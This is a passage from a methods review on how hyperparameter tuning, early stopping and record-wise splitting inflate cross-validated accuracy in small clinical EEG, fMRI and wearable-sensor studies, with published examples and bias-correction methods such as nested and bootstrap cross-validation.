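| Movement | ShallowConvNet | 54.7% | 53.4% | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Movement | DeepConvNet | 56.3% | 54.2% | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The falls with ten-fold cross-validation are far smaller than with LOSO in nearly every row. Part of the difference comes from how the medians behave, because a network can't raise its score by favoring one class when a fold contains both patients and controls. A mixed group also makes a better validation set for the same reason. Del Pup and colleagues call early stopping on the people being scored "a minor but still relevant form of data leakage", which is fair for the ten-fold results but much too mild for LOSO.

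The supplement repeats the ten-fold comparison with four more random seeds, which change how people are assigned to folds and the starting weights. Over the five seeds, DeepConvNet's ten-fold accuracy on the Parkinson's task ranged from 53% to 74%, and the drop under nested cross-validation ranged from 0.1 to 9.7 points. In three of its fifteen comparisons, the nested score was slightly higher than the leaky one. With ten folds, the inflation was usually a few points, and noise could hide it in a single run.

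In the ten-fold designs, record-wise splitting inflated scores more than early stopping without separate subjects did. For ShallowConvNet on the Alzheimer's task, the median F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 1.00 with record-wise folds, 0.59 with subject-wise folds, and 0.57 when the researchers also used separate subjects for early stopping.

### Other measurements of the same leak

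Early stopping on the test data has little effect on the score in larger datasets with independent cases. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared the leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Stopping on the test data raised the AUC by 0.008 on average and inflated the score in 76% of the datasets. With five folds and 1,900 rows, the stopping point is chosen using about 380 separate cases, which normally include both classes. A person with 196 EEG windows supplies a similar number of rows but only one diagnosis.

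Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, examined what the choice of epoch picks up. They trained networks to recognise which of three kinds of emotion a film clip had evoked, using EEG from fifteen people. They saved each network after each of its 80 epochs and divided the held-out clips into two pools. They chose the best epoch on one pool and scored that version of the network on both.

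When Suo and colleagues selected from 80 epochs instead of five, a graph-based network's accuracy rose by 6.2 points on the clips used to choose the epoch. On the other clips from the same person and recording session, it changed by −1.2 points (interval −2.7 to 0.3), so the larger search had only found an epoch that suited the clips used for selection.

The result was different when the networks trained on one recording session and classified clips from another. Choosing the epoch gave a gain of 8.1 points on the clips used to choose it, and 4.5 of those points carried over to the other clips from the same session. In two other emotion datasets, 4.3 of 8.0 points and 2.8 of 9.1 points carried over. Part of the gain can therefore come from real adaptation to one person's recording session.

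A diagnostic tool can't use that adaptation, because choosing the epoch requires the person's correct labels. In an emotion study, researchers could first show a new user a few clips with known labels, but for a new patient the label is the diagnosis the clinic is trying to make. Suo and colleagues likewise say that their retained gains do not show better performance without access to the labels.

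### Does a larger network gain more from the leak?

Del Pup and colleagues conclude that non-nested cross-validation favours larger models, which overfit the validation data. Their main evidence is that ShallowConvNet, which they call the smallest network, had the smallest drop in accuracy on both diseases and performed best under nesting. In the nested ten-fold runs, ShallowConvNet's accuracy on the same test subjects usually varied by less than 20 points when the validation group changed, while T-ResNet's varied by more than 40 points on the Parkinson's task.

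The layer tables in their supplement complicate this. EEGNet has far fewer weights than ShallowConvNet.

| Network | Weights in the Alzheimer's version | Fall, Parkinson's | Fall, Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | about 2,100 | 21.2 points | 34.5 points |
| ShallowConvNet | about 35,000 | 11.0 points | 25.1 points |
| DeepConvNet | about 276,000 | 18.3 points | 38.2 points |
| T-ResNet | about 1.1 million | 21.2 points | 28.8 points |

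The network with the fewest weights lost as much on the Parkinson's task as the one with 500 times more. Depth matches the losses somewhat better than the number of weights does, since ShallowConvNet has only two convolutional layers and the other three networks have at least four. But T-ResNet is by far the deepest and did not lose the most on the Alzheimer's task. The larger networks' scores were also more erratic than consistently inflated. Del Pup and colleagues compared 30 groups of test people per network in the ten-fold designs, and the nested median was higher than the leaky score in nine groups for DeepConvNet and eight for T-ResNet, but in only five for EEGNet and four for ShallowConvNet.

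The networks also differed in learning rate. A higher rate makes a network change more from epoch to epoch, which could increase the leak by giving early stopping more varied versions to choose from. On the Alzheimer's task, EEGNet and DeepConvNet had a rate 15 times higher than the other two and lost the most. But on the Parkinson's task, T-ResNet had the lowest rate and lost as much as any other network. Because the four networks differ in so many ways, the experiment shows that the size of the leak depends on the architecture, but not that the number of weights drives it.

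### The study's own learning rates

Del Pup and colleagues chose a learning rate for each pair of task and network from 13 candidates. To choose it, they trained a subset of the networks in the nested ten-fold design and compared the balanced accuracies on the inner validation sets, pooled over the outer folds. They then used the chosen rate in all five schemes.

This causes a small amount of tuning leakage, for the same reason as when researchers pick one configuration by its average inner score and rerun the outer loop with it. Del Pup and colleagues argue that the procedure does not favour any of the schemes, because the comparison does not use the validation scores.

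They are mostly right about the comparison. LOSO and nested LOSO used the same learning rate, so tuning inflates both by roughly the same amount and hardly changes the gap between them. The four networks also went through the same search. The nested accuracies, however, may be slightly too high. With 88 people, 13 candidates, a true accuracy near 60% and scores correlated at r = 0.7, the formula from the worked example gives an inflation of about five points if the luck carries over completely, though normally only part of it would.

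The validation scores were also too high, because early stopping had already picked the best epoch on each validation set. The excess was probably larger for learning rates that made the network's performance fluctuate from epoch to epoch, so the search may have favoured unstable settings. That would make the networks worse but would not bias the nested scores.

### Which of the two scores is wrong?

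Del Pup and colleagues ran no significance tests, because the overlapping training sets violate the tests' assumption of independence. They also say that their main comparison cannot show whether LOSO overestimates accuracy or nested LOSO underestimates it.

There is good reason to suspect some of both. Nested LOSO also uses a single person's data to decide when to stop training, although that person is not the test subject. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) notes that a small validation set has a large random error, which can mislead the decision to stop. Because each person has only one diagnosis, the error would favour the validation person's class. A healthy validation person favours an epoch at which the network leans towards "healthy", and a patient in the test fold is then misclassified.

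In the nested results for the disease tasks, accuracy for a single test person sometimes ranged over nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%, although the training sets differed by only one person. The nested LOSO score is therefore a fair measure of networks whose training was stopped at a poor point. Networks stopped using a balanced validation group would probably do better on new patients. If so, part of DeepConvNet's 38-point drop came from the nested design producing worse networks.

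In the supplement, Del Pup and colleagues checked the direction of the error, but only for the ten-fold schemes. They repeated each scheme ten times, setting aside a different tenth of the people each time, and compared the estimated accuracy with the accuracy on those people. For Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, the plain ten-fold estimates were off by 7 to 11 points on average and the nested ones by 5 to 9. The nested estimates were closer for every network, by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

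They take this as confirmation that the leaky schemes are optimistic. The evidence is convincing for record-wise splitting, where the check found large positive errors. It is weak for early stopping, because the differences are small beside a spread of 3 to 7 points and the table gives absolute errors, which do not show whether an estimate was too high or too low. Even a perfect method would miss by several points when the comparison is based on eight or nine people. The check required too much computation to run for LOSO, so the largest gaps in the study have not been tested this way.

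### How many folds to use

Del Pup and colleagues recommend a nested design for every EEG study that trains deep networks to classify new people, with the number of folds depending on the number of people:

- With 20 people or fewer, use nested LOSO, which takes at most 20 × 19 = 380 training runs.
- With up to 50 people, hold out one person at a time in the outer loop and use ten inner folds, for at most 500 runs.
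- With more than 50 people, use ten outer and ten inner folds, which always takes 100 runs.

For the middle group, they prefer ten inner folds to an inner LOSO because weights chosen on a group should generalise better than weights chosen on one person. That argument applies at least as strongly to studies with 20 people, yet they recommend single-person validation sets for those. Validation pairs of one patient and one control would probably be safer and would halve the number of runs.

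These counts cover one configuration. The invented study of 30 people would need 300 runs with fixed settings. Choosing among the team's 27 configurations would require training all of them in each inner split, for a total of 8,100 runs.

An option that takes less computation is to hold out one fixed group of the training people and use it to decide when to stop training in every fold. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) accepts either a held-out validation set or nested cross-validation. Del Pup and colleagues object that the result then depends on who is in that group, and that researchers could try several groups and keep the one that gave the best result. They calculated the extreme case by taking, for each test person, the validation person who gave the best result. DeepConvNet's medians rose to 100% on the Parkinson's task, 99% on the Alzheimer's task and 64% on the movement task,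 as high as or higher than in the leaky LOSO runs.

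## Three published studies that tuned on all subjects and also ran a stricter test

Del Pup and colleagues could measure the early-stopping leak because they ran a leaky and a clean design on the same recordings. Most clinical papers report only one design, so readers have to guess how much tuning raised the score. Three papers, on depression, eating and language after stroke, each report a cross-validated score next to a stricter test. The methods sections show that the researchers tuned on all subjects in the eating study but not in the depression study, although a quick reading of the depression paper suggests that they did. In the stroke study, the researchers seem to have tuned on all subjects even in the analysis they call nested.

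### Depression: nine searches for 296 people

Nakano, Takamura and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI*, tried to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people using brain scans taken at rest. For each person, they calculated how closely activity in each pair of 137 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave 9,316 measurements. Four sites in Hiroshima supplied 148 patients and 148 controls. A fifth site, in Chiba, supplied 15 patients and 47 controls for a separate test.

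They compared four types of classifier and tuned three of them by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the scores of earlier trials to decide which configuration to try next. According to the methods section, they divided "the whole data" into nine folds for this search, and a reader who stops there would expect tuning leakage. But no search used all nine folds. If the test person is in the ninth fold, the procedure is:

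1. Set aside the ninth fold, about 33 people, and tune on the other 263 by eight-fold cross-validation.
2. Train a classifier with the winning settings on everyone except the test person, including the rest of the ninth fold.
3. Use this classifier to diagnose the test person.

The test person's diagnosis doesn't influence the hyperparameters, so the tuning is nested. Everyone in a fold shares one set of hyperparameters, so each classifier needs nine searches instead of 296. Nakano and colleagues took the scheme from a 2016 autism study, *A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder*, where feature selection was too slow to repeat for each of 181 people. In the invented study of 30 patients, using ten groups of three would reduce the number of training runs from 4,080 to 10 × 5 × 27 + 30 = 1,380. Each final network would still train on 29 people.

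Nakano and colleagues still chose the classifier outside the loop, picking the SVM because its LOSO accuracy, 73.3%, was the best of the four. By the formula from the worked example, picking the best of four equally good classifiers would add one to three percentage points to the reported accuracy for 296 people. They also varied the cut-off for selecting connections, but their standard value gave the best accuracy, and accuracy was fairly stable over a wide range of cut-offs.

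### A fall that tuning did not cause

Accuracy fell much further when Nakano and colleagues tested the classifier at sites that had supplied no training data. They first trained and tuned on three Hiroshima sites and tested on the fourth, then trained on all four and tested on Chiba.

| Test | People scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LOSO, all four Hiroshima sites | 296 | 73.3% |
| Site 1 held out | 118 | 50%, everyone called healthy |
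| Site 2 held out | 24 | 50%, everyone called depressed |
| Site 3 held out | 44 | 50%, everyone called healthy |
| Site 4 held out | 110 | 63% |
| Chiba, after calibration | 30 | 54.7% |
| Chiba, after calibration, one subtype of depression | 22 | 71.9% |

The average accuracy at the held-out Hiroshima sites, weighted by site size, is about 55%, 18 points below the LOSO score for the same 296 people. Hyperparameter tuning can't have caused this gap, because the search excluded the test subjects in both designs.

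The likely cause is the correction for differences between scanners. Before training, Nakano and colleagues used a regression to subtract the effects of age, sex and site from every connection. In LOSO, the training data include other people from the test person's site, so the regression can estimate how far that scanner shifts each measurement. When a whole site is missing from the training data, the regression cannot estimate its shift, so the shift stays in the data. At three sites, this shift seems to have pushed everyone to the same side of the classifier's decision boundary.

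Nakano and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier relied on site bias rather than on features of depression is stronger than the results require. Every Hiroshima site had as many patients as controls, so site alone could not predict the diagnosis. A classifier can also rank people well within a site and still put them all on one side of the decision boundary. A version trained only on patients with melancholic depression, a severe subtype, had AUCs of 0.66, 0.50, 0.82 and 0.79 at the four held-out sites. Some signal therefore probably carried over, except at site 2, which had only six such patients.

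They estimated the shift at Chiba from some of the site's healthy controls, corrected for it, and tested the classifier on the patients and an equal number of the remaining controls. They repeated this with 100 random choices of controls. The average accuracy was 54.7% with all patients and 71.9% with only the melancholic ones. The second figure is based on 11 patients and 11 controls and has a standard error of about 10 points, so much of the improvement could be due to chance.

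### External validation as a check on tuning

External validation, which tests a finished model on a separately collected cohort, avoids tuning leakage because nobody in that cohort influenced the settings. But the drop from the internal score to the external one is a poor measure of leakage because it also reflects differences between scanners, differences between patients and the noise of a small test group. In Chiba, for example, the controls averaged 24 years old and the patients 40, a much wider gap than at any Hiroshima site. A reader who saw only the drop from 73.3% to 54.7% might well attribute it to the tuning.

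Researchers can separate these causes by also calculating a nested score on the original patients. The drop from the flat score to the nested score estimates the inflation from tuning, and the drop from the nested score to the external one comes from everything else. Nakano and colleagues' results show only the second drop, which was large.

An external cohort can also test choices that no inner loop repeats. Several of the same researchers worked on *Primary functional brain connections associated with melancholic major depressive disorder* (2020). Their classifier reached only 60% accuracy in leave-one-out testing on all types of depression. Restricting the analysis to melancholic patients raised the accuracy to 84%, but in a separate cohort of 51 people from another site it was 69%. The restriction had a medical basis, since this subtype responds better to drugs, but the researchers made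 it after seeing the 60% result. The 15-point drop could reflect that choice, the new site or chance, because the standard error for 51 people is about 6.5 points.

The check works only if researchers use the external cohort once. Nakano and colleagues tested the Chiba data with and without calibration, with all patients and with melancholic patients only, and with several classifiers, of which the SVM did best. Picking the best of these results inflates the reported accuracy, just as picking the best cross-validated score does.

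### Eating episodes: tuning on the scored people

Vedovelli and colleagues come closest to measuring tuning leakage directly. Nineteen healthy adults aged 20 to 30 wore a smartwatch during four meals in a university cafeteria, and two raters marked the eating movements on video. The classifiers predicted whether the wearer was eating in each of 26,304 overlapping five-second windows, 27% of which were labelled as eating.

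They tuned three methods that combine many decision trees, including XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The search covered 100 to 1,000 trees, tree depths of 3 to 15, learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3, and a minimum of 2 to 40 samples per leaf (the end of a branch). They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a fixed number of trials evenly over these ranges, and dropped weak configurations early. They don't report how many configurations they tried, so readers can't apply the best-of-k formula.

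| Model | Balanced accuracy, default settings | Balanced accuracy, tuned on the scored people |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.615 | 0.642 |
| LightGBM | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Random forest | 0.578 | 0.578 |

For the nested version, they held out one person at a time and tuned on the other 18, using five inner folds that kept each person's data together. The tuned tree models' nested scores differed from those in the table by at most 0.005. XGBoost's nested score was therefore at least 0.637, so most of its gain over the default settings remained under nested validation. Tuning did not raise the other two scores.

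The main reason for the small difference is probably that everyone supplied both eating and non-eating windows, so each person's balanced accuracy usually fell somewhere in the middle of the scale. The 95% interval for tuned XGBoost was 0.612 to 0.671, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the task had been to diagnose 19 people, each person would count as either right or wrong, and the standard error at the same accuracy would be about 11 points. Tuning could then have exploited about seven times as much chance variation. The early-stopping leak in the EEG movement task was probably small for the same reason.

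The ranges were wide, so the settings probably also differed in quality, which would make part of the winner's lead real. If the search had compared 20 equally good configurations with a correlation of 0.7 between their scores, the formula would give an inflation of 1.5 points, three times the largest reported difference.

Vedovelli and colleagues found no evidence of optimism from the selection, a fair conclusion for their tree models. But applying the half-point figure to a diagnostic study of 19 patients would be a mistake, because half a point becomes nearly four when scaled in proportion to the standard error.

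The decision threshold had a more visible effect on another model in the paper, the Transformer. This neural network gives each window a probability of eating, and windows above the threshold count as eating. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.30 using the pooled LOSO predictions for all 19 people. The network then detected 69.1% of the eating windows, the highest share of the eleven models. When they chose the threshold inside a nested loop, the share fell to 64.9%, and the advantage over tuned XGBoost was not statistically significant. Not all of this drop is optimism, because changing the threshold trades missed meals against false alarms, and the search had maximised balanced accuracy, not the share of eating windows detected.

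### Reporting a score obtained after selection

Vedovelli and colleagues are unusually open about these choices. In a note under their results table, they call the tuned scores "post-selection" estimates and refer readers to the nested check. They also disclose a leak in an earlier version of another experiment, which adapted the classifier to individual users. Some adaptation windows had overlapped with the test windows. After they fixed the leak and removed an input closely related to the correct answer, adaptation gave only a modest and variable improvement.

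They also published a comparison of five window lengths on all 19 people, in which balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.033. They justify the five-second window by its steadier statistics and by earlier studies of eating gestures, not by its score. The comparison shows that the choice of window length could have changed the result by more than the nested check found for the tree settings.

Teams that can't run nested cross-validation can still label a tuned score as post-selection, list every configuration they tried, and report the score with default settings. The default score takes only one more cross-validation, and the gap between it and the tuned score is a rough ceiling on the inflation. XGBoost's tuned score was 2.7 points above its default score, so tuning on the scored people can't have added much more than 2.7 points unless the search picked settings that were worse than the defaults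 on new people.

### Language after stroke: 9,000 configurations and a pooled winner

In *A comparison of feature extraction methods for prediction of neuropsychological scores*, Calesella, Testolin and colleagues (2021) compared plain and nested leave-one-out on the same patients. They predicted the language scores of 95 people from brain scans taken one to two weeks after a stroke. Each person had one row of 52,326 connections between brain regions, so leave-one-out is the same as LOSO here.

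They first compressed the connections into a smaller set of features, using four methods. They extracted these features from all patients but without the language scores, so this step could not fit chance patterns in the scores. They then predicted the score with elastic-net regression, which penalises large weights. The grid had 18 feature counts, 100 penalty strengths and five mixtures of two penalty types, or 9,000 configurations for each method.

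The plain version was flat leave-one-out cross-validation. In the nested version, they held out each patient in turn and tuned by leave-one-out on the other 94. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

| Feature extraction method | Plain leave-one-out | "Nested", mean settings | "Nested", median settings |
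|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Calesella and colleagues concluded that the plain scheme performs as well as the nested one when researchers combine the settings by the median or the most frequent value. They also refer readers to Wainer and Cawley's benchmark of the two schemes.

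However, the last two columns don't appear to hold ordinary nested scores. The 95 searches could choose different settings, so Calesella and colleagues combined the chosen settings into one set and scored a model with that set on the same patients. Each patient had taken part in 94 of the 95 searches, so this is the leak described earlier, in which researchers pool the winning settings and rerun the outer loop.

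The exact match between the plain and median columns is weak evidence that plain leave-one-out did not inflate the score. Any two of the searches share 93 of their 94 patients, so most of them probably chose settings close to those of the plain search. Taking the median of those settings then gives much the same configuration and the same score.

The mean column is no better as a measure of leakage. The penalty strengths ranged from 0.00001 to 100,000, so a single unusual search can greatly change their average. For matrix factorisation, the plain search chose a strength of 0.04. If 94 searches had chosen 0.04 and one had chosen 100, the mean would be about 1.1, which is 27 times as strong. Calesella and colleagues also attribute the poor results to outliers. The drop from 0.44 to 0.29 probably reflects a badly chosen penalty, not the removal of optimism.

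An ordinary nested score can be calculated without combined settings. The nested procedure already produces the 95 predictions required, but the article reports only the combined versions. The code is public, so other researchers could calculate the ordinary score.

The same pooling appears in *Predicting Post-Stroke Somatosensory Function from Resting-State Functional Connectivity*, a study of 40 stroke patients. The researchers ran a nested leave-one-out search, then fixed the final settings by a majority vote over all the folds. A 2025 stroke study, *Latent dimension linking functional connectivity with post-stroke deficits across multiple domains*, shows that this vote is unnecessary. For each left-out patient, its researchers chose the penalty by leave-one-out on the other patients, trained on all of those patients with that penalty, and predicted the left-out patient's score.

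Because the two schemes seemed to agree for language, Calesella and colleagues used only the plain one for verbal and spatial memory. Optimistic bias could matter more for the memory scores, since there were only 78 patients and the best R² values were 0.34 and 0.24. For verbal memory, the R² of dictionary learning was 0.18 with the penalty type fixed at one extreme and 0.07 at the other.

They also report that their models based on principal components predicted better than those in an earlier study of the same dataset. The earlier researchers had kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance instead of tuning the number. Part of the improvement may be optimistic bias, because the newer researchers chose from more settings and used data from the patients they scored to make the choice.

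### When the inflation is likely to be large

Only the smartwatch study isolates the effect of including the test subjects in tuning, so any pattern across the three studies is an inference from very few cases.

The number of configurations seems to be a poor guide on its own to how much tuning inflates accuracy. The stroke grid had 9,000 per method, but neighbouring penalty strengths differed by only about 26%, and models that similar make nearly the same predictions, so the grid had far fewer distinct choices. By contrast, choosing a single threshold inside a nested loop lowered the share of eating windows that the Transformer detected by about four percentage points, though optimistic tuning did not account for the whole drop.

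A weak signal doesn't guarantee a large inflation. The smartwatch classifiers were not far above chance, yet nested cross-validation changed the tree models' scores by half a point at most. The noise in each score probably mattered more, and that depends on the number of people and on whether each person has one label or many. With equal noise, a weak signal should still increase the inflation, because there are fewer real differences between configurations to outweigh the chance ones.

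A model's flexibility matters because it affects how much the predictions change with the settings. Tuning left the random forest's score unchanged, so a search had little to exploit. It has much more to exploit in a neural network that gives different diagnoses after a small change in learning rate. Inflation should therefore be largest when researchers tune such a network on a few dozen people with one diagnosis each. None of the three papers tests that combination, and the EEG experiments with early stopping come closest.

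## 115 datasets: the case that nested cross-validation is often unnecessary

Nested tuning changed the smartwatch scores by half a point at most, and in the invented 30-patient study it takes five times as many training runs as flat cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley argue that the extra computation is usually not worthwhile when a practitioner only needs to choose an algorithm. Flat cross-validation ranks each classifier by the score of its best hyperparameter setting, while nested cross-validation ranks it by its outer score. The practitioner keeps only the top-ranked classifier, so the flat ranking is good enough if it puts a good one first, even if all its scores are too high.

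### How often both methods chose the same algorithm

Wainer and Cawley tested this on 115 public two-class datasets, using 12 algorithms with one to three hyperparameters each. They randomly split each dataset in half six times. On one half, they ran flat five-fold cross-validation and nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds, and noted which algorithm each method ranked first. They then trained the chosen algorithms on that half and tested them on the other.

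Both methods used the same hyperparameters for any given algorithm, because nested cross-validation is followed by a final search that is the same as the one in flat cross-validation. The two methods therefore produced the same classifier whenever they chose the same algorithm.

| Algorithms compared | Measure | Same choice | Same choice if picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | Accuracy | 71% | 33% |
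| Best three | AUC | 76% | 33% |
| Best three | F1 score | 78% | 33% |
| All 12 | Accuracy | 62% | 8% |
| Best three, 32 datasets with at least 2,000 cases | Accuracy | 80% | 33% |
| All 12, the same 32 datasets | Accuracy | 71% | 8% |

The best three were random forest, an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, and gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost.

### The threshold of irrelevance

In the remaining cases, nested cross-validation might have picked a better algorithm. Wainer and Cawley calculated its gain by subtracting the accuracy of the flat choice from that of the nested choice, both measured on the other half of the data, and averaging the difference over the six splits. To judge whether a gain mattered, they compared it with a "threshold of irrelevance" calculated separately for each dataset.

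The threshold is the error in the nested estimate itself. Suppose nested cross-validation estimates an algorithm's accuracy at 82.0%, and the algorithm scores 81.2% on the other half. The estimate was off by 0.8 points, so a smaller difference between two algorithms is hard to tell from noise. When the two methods chose different algorithms, Wainer and Cawley calculated this error for both algorithms and used the smaller one, which makes the test stricter. They then averaged these errors over the six splits.

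The median threshold was 0.41 percentage points, the mean was 0.89 and the largest was 8.06. The typical gain from nesting was smaller than the threshold, by a median of 0.1 points, whether the study compared three algorithms or twelve. This difference was statistically significant in both cases.

The calculation favours this result in one way. Flat selection sometimes finds the better algorithm, so its gains and losses over the six splits can cancel out, while the errors that make up the threshold are all positive. But Wainer and Cawley reached the same conclusion when they compared gains with thresholds split by split, where nothing cancels. Not every procedure passes the test, since always using random forest, the best-ranked algorithm, without comparing any others lost more accuracy than the threshold allowed.

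### The flat score is still too high

Wainer and Cawley say that the accuracy from flat cross-validation is biased upward. The bias doesn't harm the choice of algorithm as long as it is about the same for every candidate. Their experiment measures how good that choice is, not how much the winning score is inflated.

The accuracy lost through flat selection can be very different from the amount by which it inflates the reported accuracy. In the invented study on random data, all 27 configurations are equally useless, so flat selection loses no accuracy and would pass any threshold of irrelevance, yet the reported accuracy can be as high as 68%.

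Guidance for medical researchers is stricter about the reported score. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* (2023) calls it misleading to try several models or parameter values and report only the best result. It recommends testing the chosen model on independent data or, if there are none, repeating the selection inside the cross-validation.

Wainer and Cawley also limit their conclusion to practitioners who want a good classifier for one problem. It doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another, because flat cross-validation can rank algorithms differently from nested cross-validation. Gradient boosting had the best average rank by flat scores and the third best by nested scores, while random forest moved from third to first. Wainer and Cawley suspect that gradient boosting benefited from having one more hyperparameter to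 tune than the other two algorithms in the top three. A clinical paper that reports a new network beating several older methods makes this kind of comparison.

### From 115 datasets to 30 patients

The 115 datasets ranged from about a hundred cases to about 100,000. The bias of flat cross-validation generally shrinks as datasets grow, so Wainer and Cawley reason that nesting is even less necessary on datasets larger than theirs. For the same reason, their result is a weaker guide for smaller datasets. Flat and nested cross-validation agreed more often on the datasets with at least 2,000 cases, so they would probably agree less often on data from 30 patients.

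The threshold would also stop being useful. Splitting 30 patients in half leaves 15 for tuning and 15 for testing. If the true accuracy is 70%, the nested estimate and the test score each have a standard error of about 12 points, and they would differ by about 13 points on average. With a threshold that large, almost any difference between two algorithms would count as irrelevant.

Wainer and Cawley are less confident that their conclusion holds for algorithms with many more hyperparameters than the ones they tested, such as deep networks and XGBoost. Small clinical studies that train EEG networks have to choose a learning rate, dropout rate, batch size, number of layers and stopping epoch, which is often more hyperparameters than any of the 12 tested algorithms had.

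### When tuning makes the model worse

The warning about many hyperparameters comes from earlier work by Gavin Cawley himself. Cawley and Talbot showed that a large search can harm the model as well as inflate its score. They used kernel ridge regression, a relative of the SVM that classifies a new case by how similar it is to each training case. A formula called a kernel turns the distance between two cases into a similarity between 0 and 1, and they compared two versions of it:

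- One width for all features: similarity = exp(−η × Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)
- One width per feature: similarity = exp(−Σ ηᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the two cases' values for feature i, and η is a hyperparameter that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a separate ηᵢ for each feature, the search can remove a useless feature by setting its ηᵢ to zero. The flexible kernel is the same as the simple one when all the ηᵢ are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse.

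Cawley and Talbot tuned both kernels on 13 benchmark datasets by minimising the squared leave-one-out error on the training cases. They measured the error rate on separate test cases, averaging over 100 random splits for most datasets. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the kernel with a single width, and the second is for the kernel with one width per feature.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features | Leave-one-out error that the search minimised | Error rate on test cases |
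|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 170 | 13 | 42.6 → 37.0 | 16.7% → 22.8% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 70.6 → 66.8 | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 → 56.4 | 9.8% → 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 → 44.5 | 3.0% → 2.2% |

The flexible kernel scored better in the search on 11 of the 13 datasets but had a higher test error on ten. It was significantly better only on the image data, which had the most training cases.

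Cawley and Talbot also tracked this during the search, using 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each and adjusting the widths step by step. On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. By then, further changes were fitting chance patterns in the 64 cases instead of improving predictions on new ones.

Nested cross-validation doesn't prevent this. It would give the heart disease researchers a fair estimate of the flexible kernel's error, about 23%, but their classifier would still be worse than one with the simple kernel. A smaller search, or one that stops early, helps patients more.

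Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias in the frozen-settings design. With the single-width kernel, which has only two hyperparameters to tune, the design underestimated the error rate on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This supports Wainer and Cawley's view that tuning a few hyperparameters on hundreds of cases does little damage. The largest bias, on the breast cancer data, would be about 3 points for 30 patients if it grew in proportion to the standard error.

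### Correcting the score without more training

Flat cross-validation already produces a prediction for every patient from every configuration. Several methods use these predictions to estimate and remove the optimism in seconds instead of weeks.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation* (2009), compare the overall winner with the best configuration in each fold:

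corrected error = e(θ̂) + (1/K) × Σₖ [eₖ(θ̂) − eₖ(θ̂ₖ)]

Here e(θ̂) is the winner's cross-validated error, K is the number of folds, eₖ(θ̂) is the winner's error in fold k, and eₖ(θ̂ₖ) is the lowest error that any configuration reached in that fold. The difference in brackets shows how much a configuration gains from being the best on one particular group of people. In a cancer dataset with 4,718 genes, the winner's error was 4.7% and the correction was 2.7 points, so the corrected error was 7.4%, compared with 8% on separate test samples.

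Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction needs several people in each fold. With 40 cases, ten folds and 1,000 random features, the true error was 50%, but the corrected estimate was 58% for nearest neighbours, 55% for gradient boosting, and between 50% and 51% for the other three classifiers.

*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis, 2018) explains that the correction can fail completely with leave-one-out. Each fold is then a single person, and at least one of many configurations will usually classify that person correctly, making the fold's lowest error zero. When this happens in every fold, the correction doubles the winning configuration's error. In the invented study, it would change a winning accuracy of 68% to 36%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

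Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, instead average the errors of all the configurations:

corrected error = Σⱼ wⱼ × eⱼ

The error of configuration j is eⱼ, and its weight wⱼ is the estimated probability that it would have the lowest error in a new sample of the same size. Suppose three configurations have errors of 30%, 34% and 40% and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The corrected error is 18 + 10.2 + 4 = 32.2%. Bernau and colleagues calculate the weights by assuming that the errors follow a joint normal distribution and estimating its spread from repeated random splits of the data.

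They tested the method on four cancer datasets with 38 to 102 patients, replacing the diagnoses with random ones so that the true error was 50%. They tuned one type of classifier in four of the eight comparisons and chose among seven classifiers in the other four.

| Estimate | Average error in the eight comparisons (true value 50%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest error, uncorrected | 44.0–46.9% |
| Weighted average | 46.2–48.4% |
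| Nested cross-validation | 49.2–50.5% |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction | 53.2–55.8% |

The weighted average removed only about 40 to 50% of the optimism, probably because a configuration that did well by luck also gets a large weight. On data without any signal, all configurations should count equally. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite later work in which a version of this method was still optimistic with 40 or fewer cases.

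In return, the corrected error always lies between the lowest and highest errors of the configurations. Bernau and colleagues count this as an advantage over nested cross-validation, whose result also depends on the random split into inner folds. In their tests, nested cross-validation occasionally gave a higher error than that of the worst classifier, though only on the 38-patient leukaemia dataset.

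### Bootstrap bias correction

The most promising substitute for small studies is the one that Tsamardinos and colleagues propose themselves. It repeats the choice of the winner many times on random resamples of the stored predictions. For the invented study, the researchers would start with a table of 30 rows, one per patient, and 27 columns, one per configuration, that holds the flat LOSO predictions. Then they would:

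1. Draw 30 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it. On average, this picks about 19 different patients and leaves out 11.
2. Find the configuration with the highest accuracy on the drawn rows.
3. Calculate that configuration's accuracy on the patients left out.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

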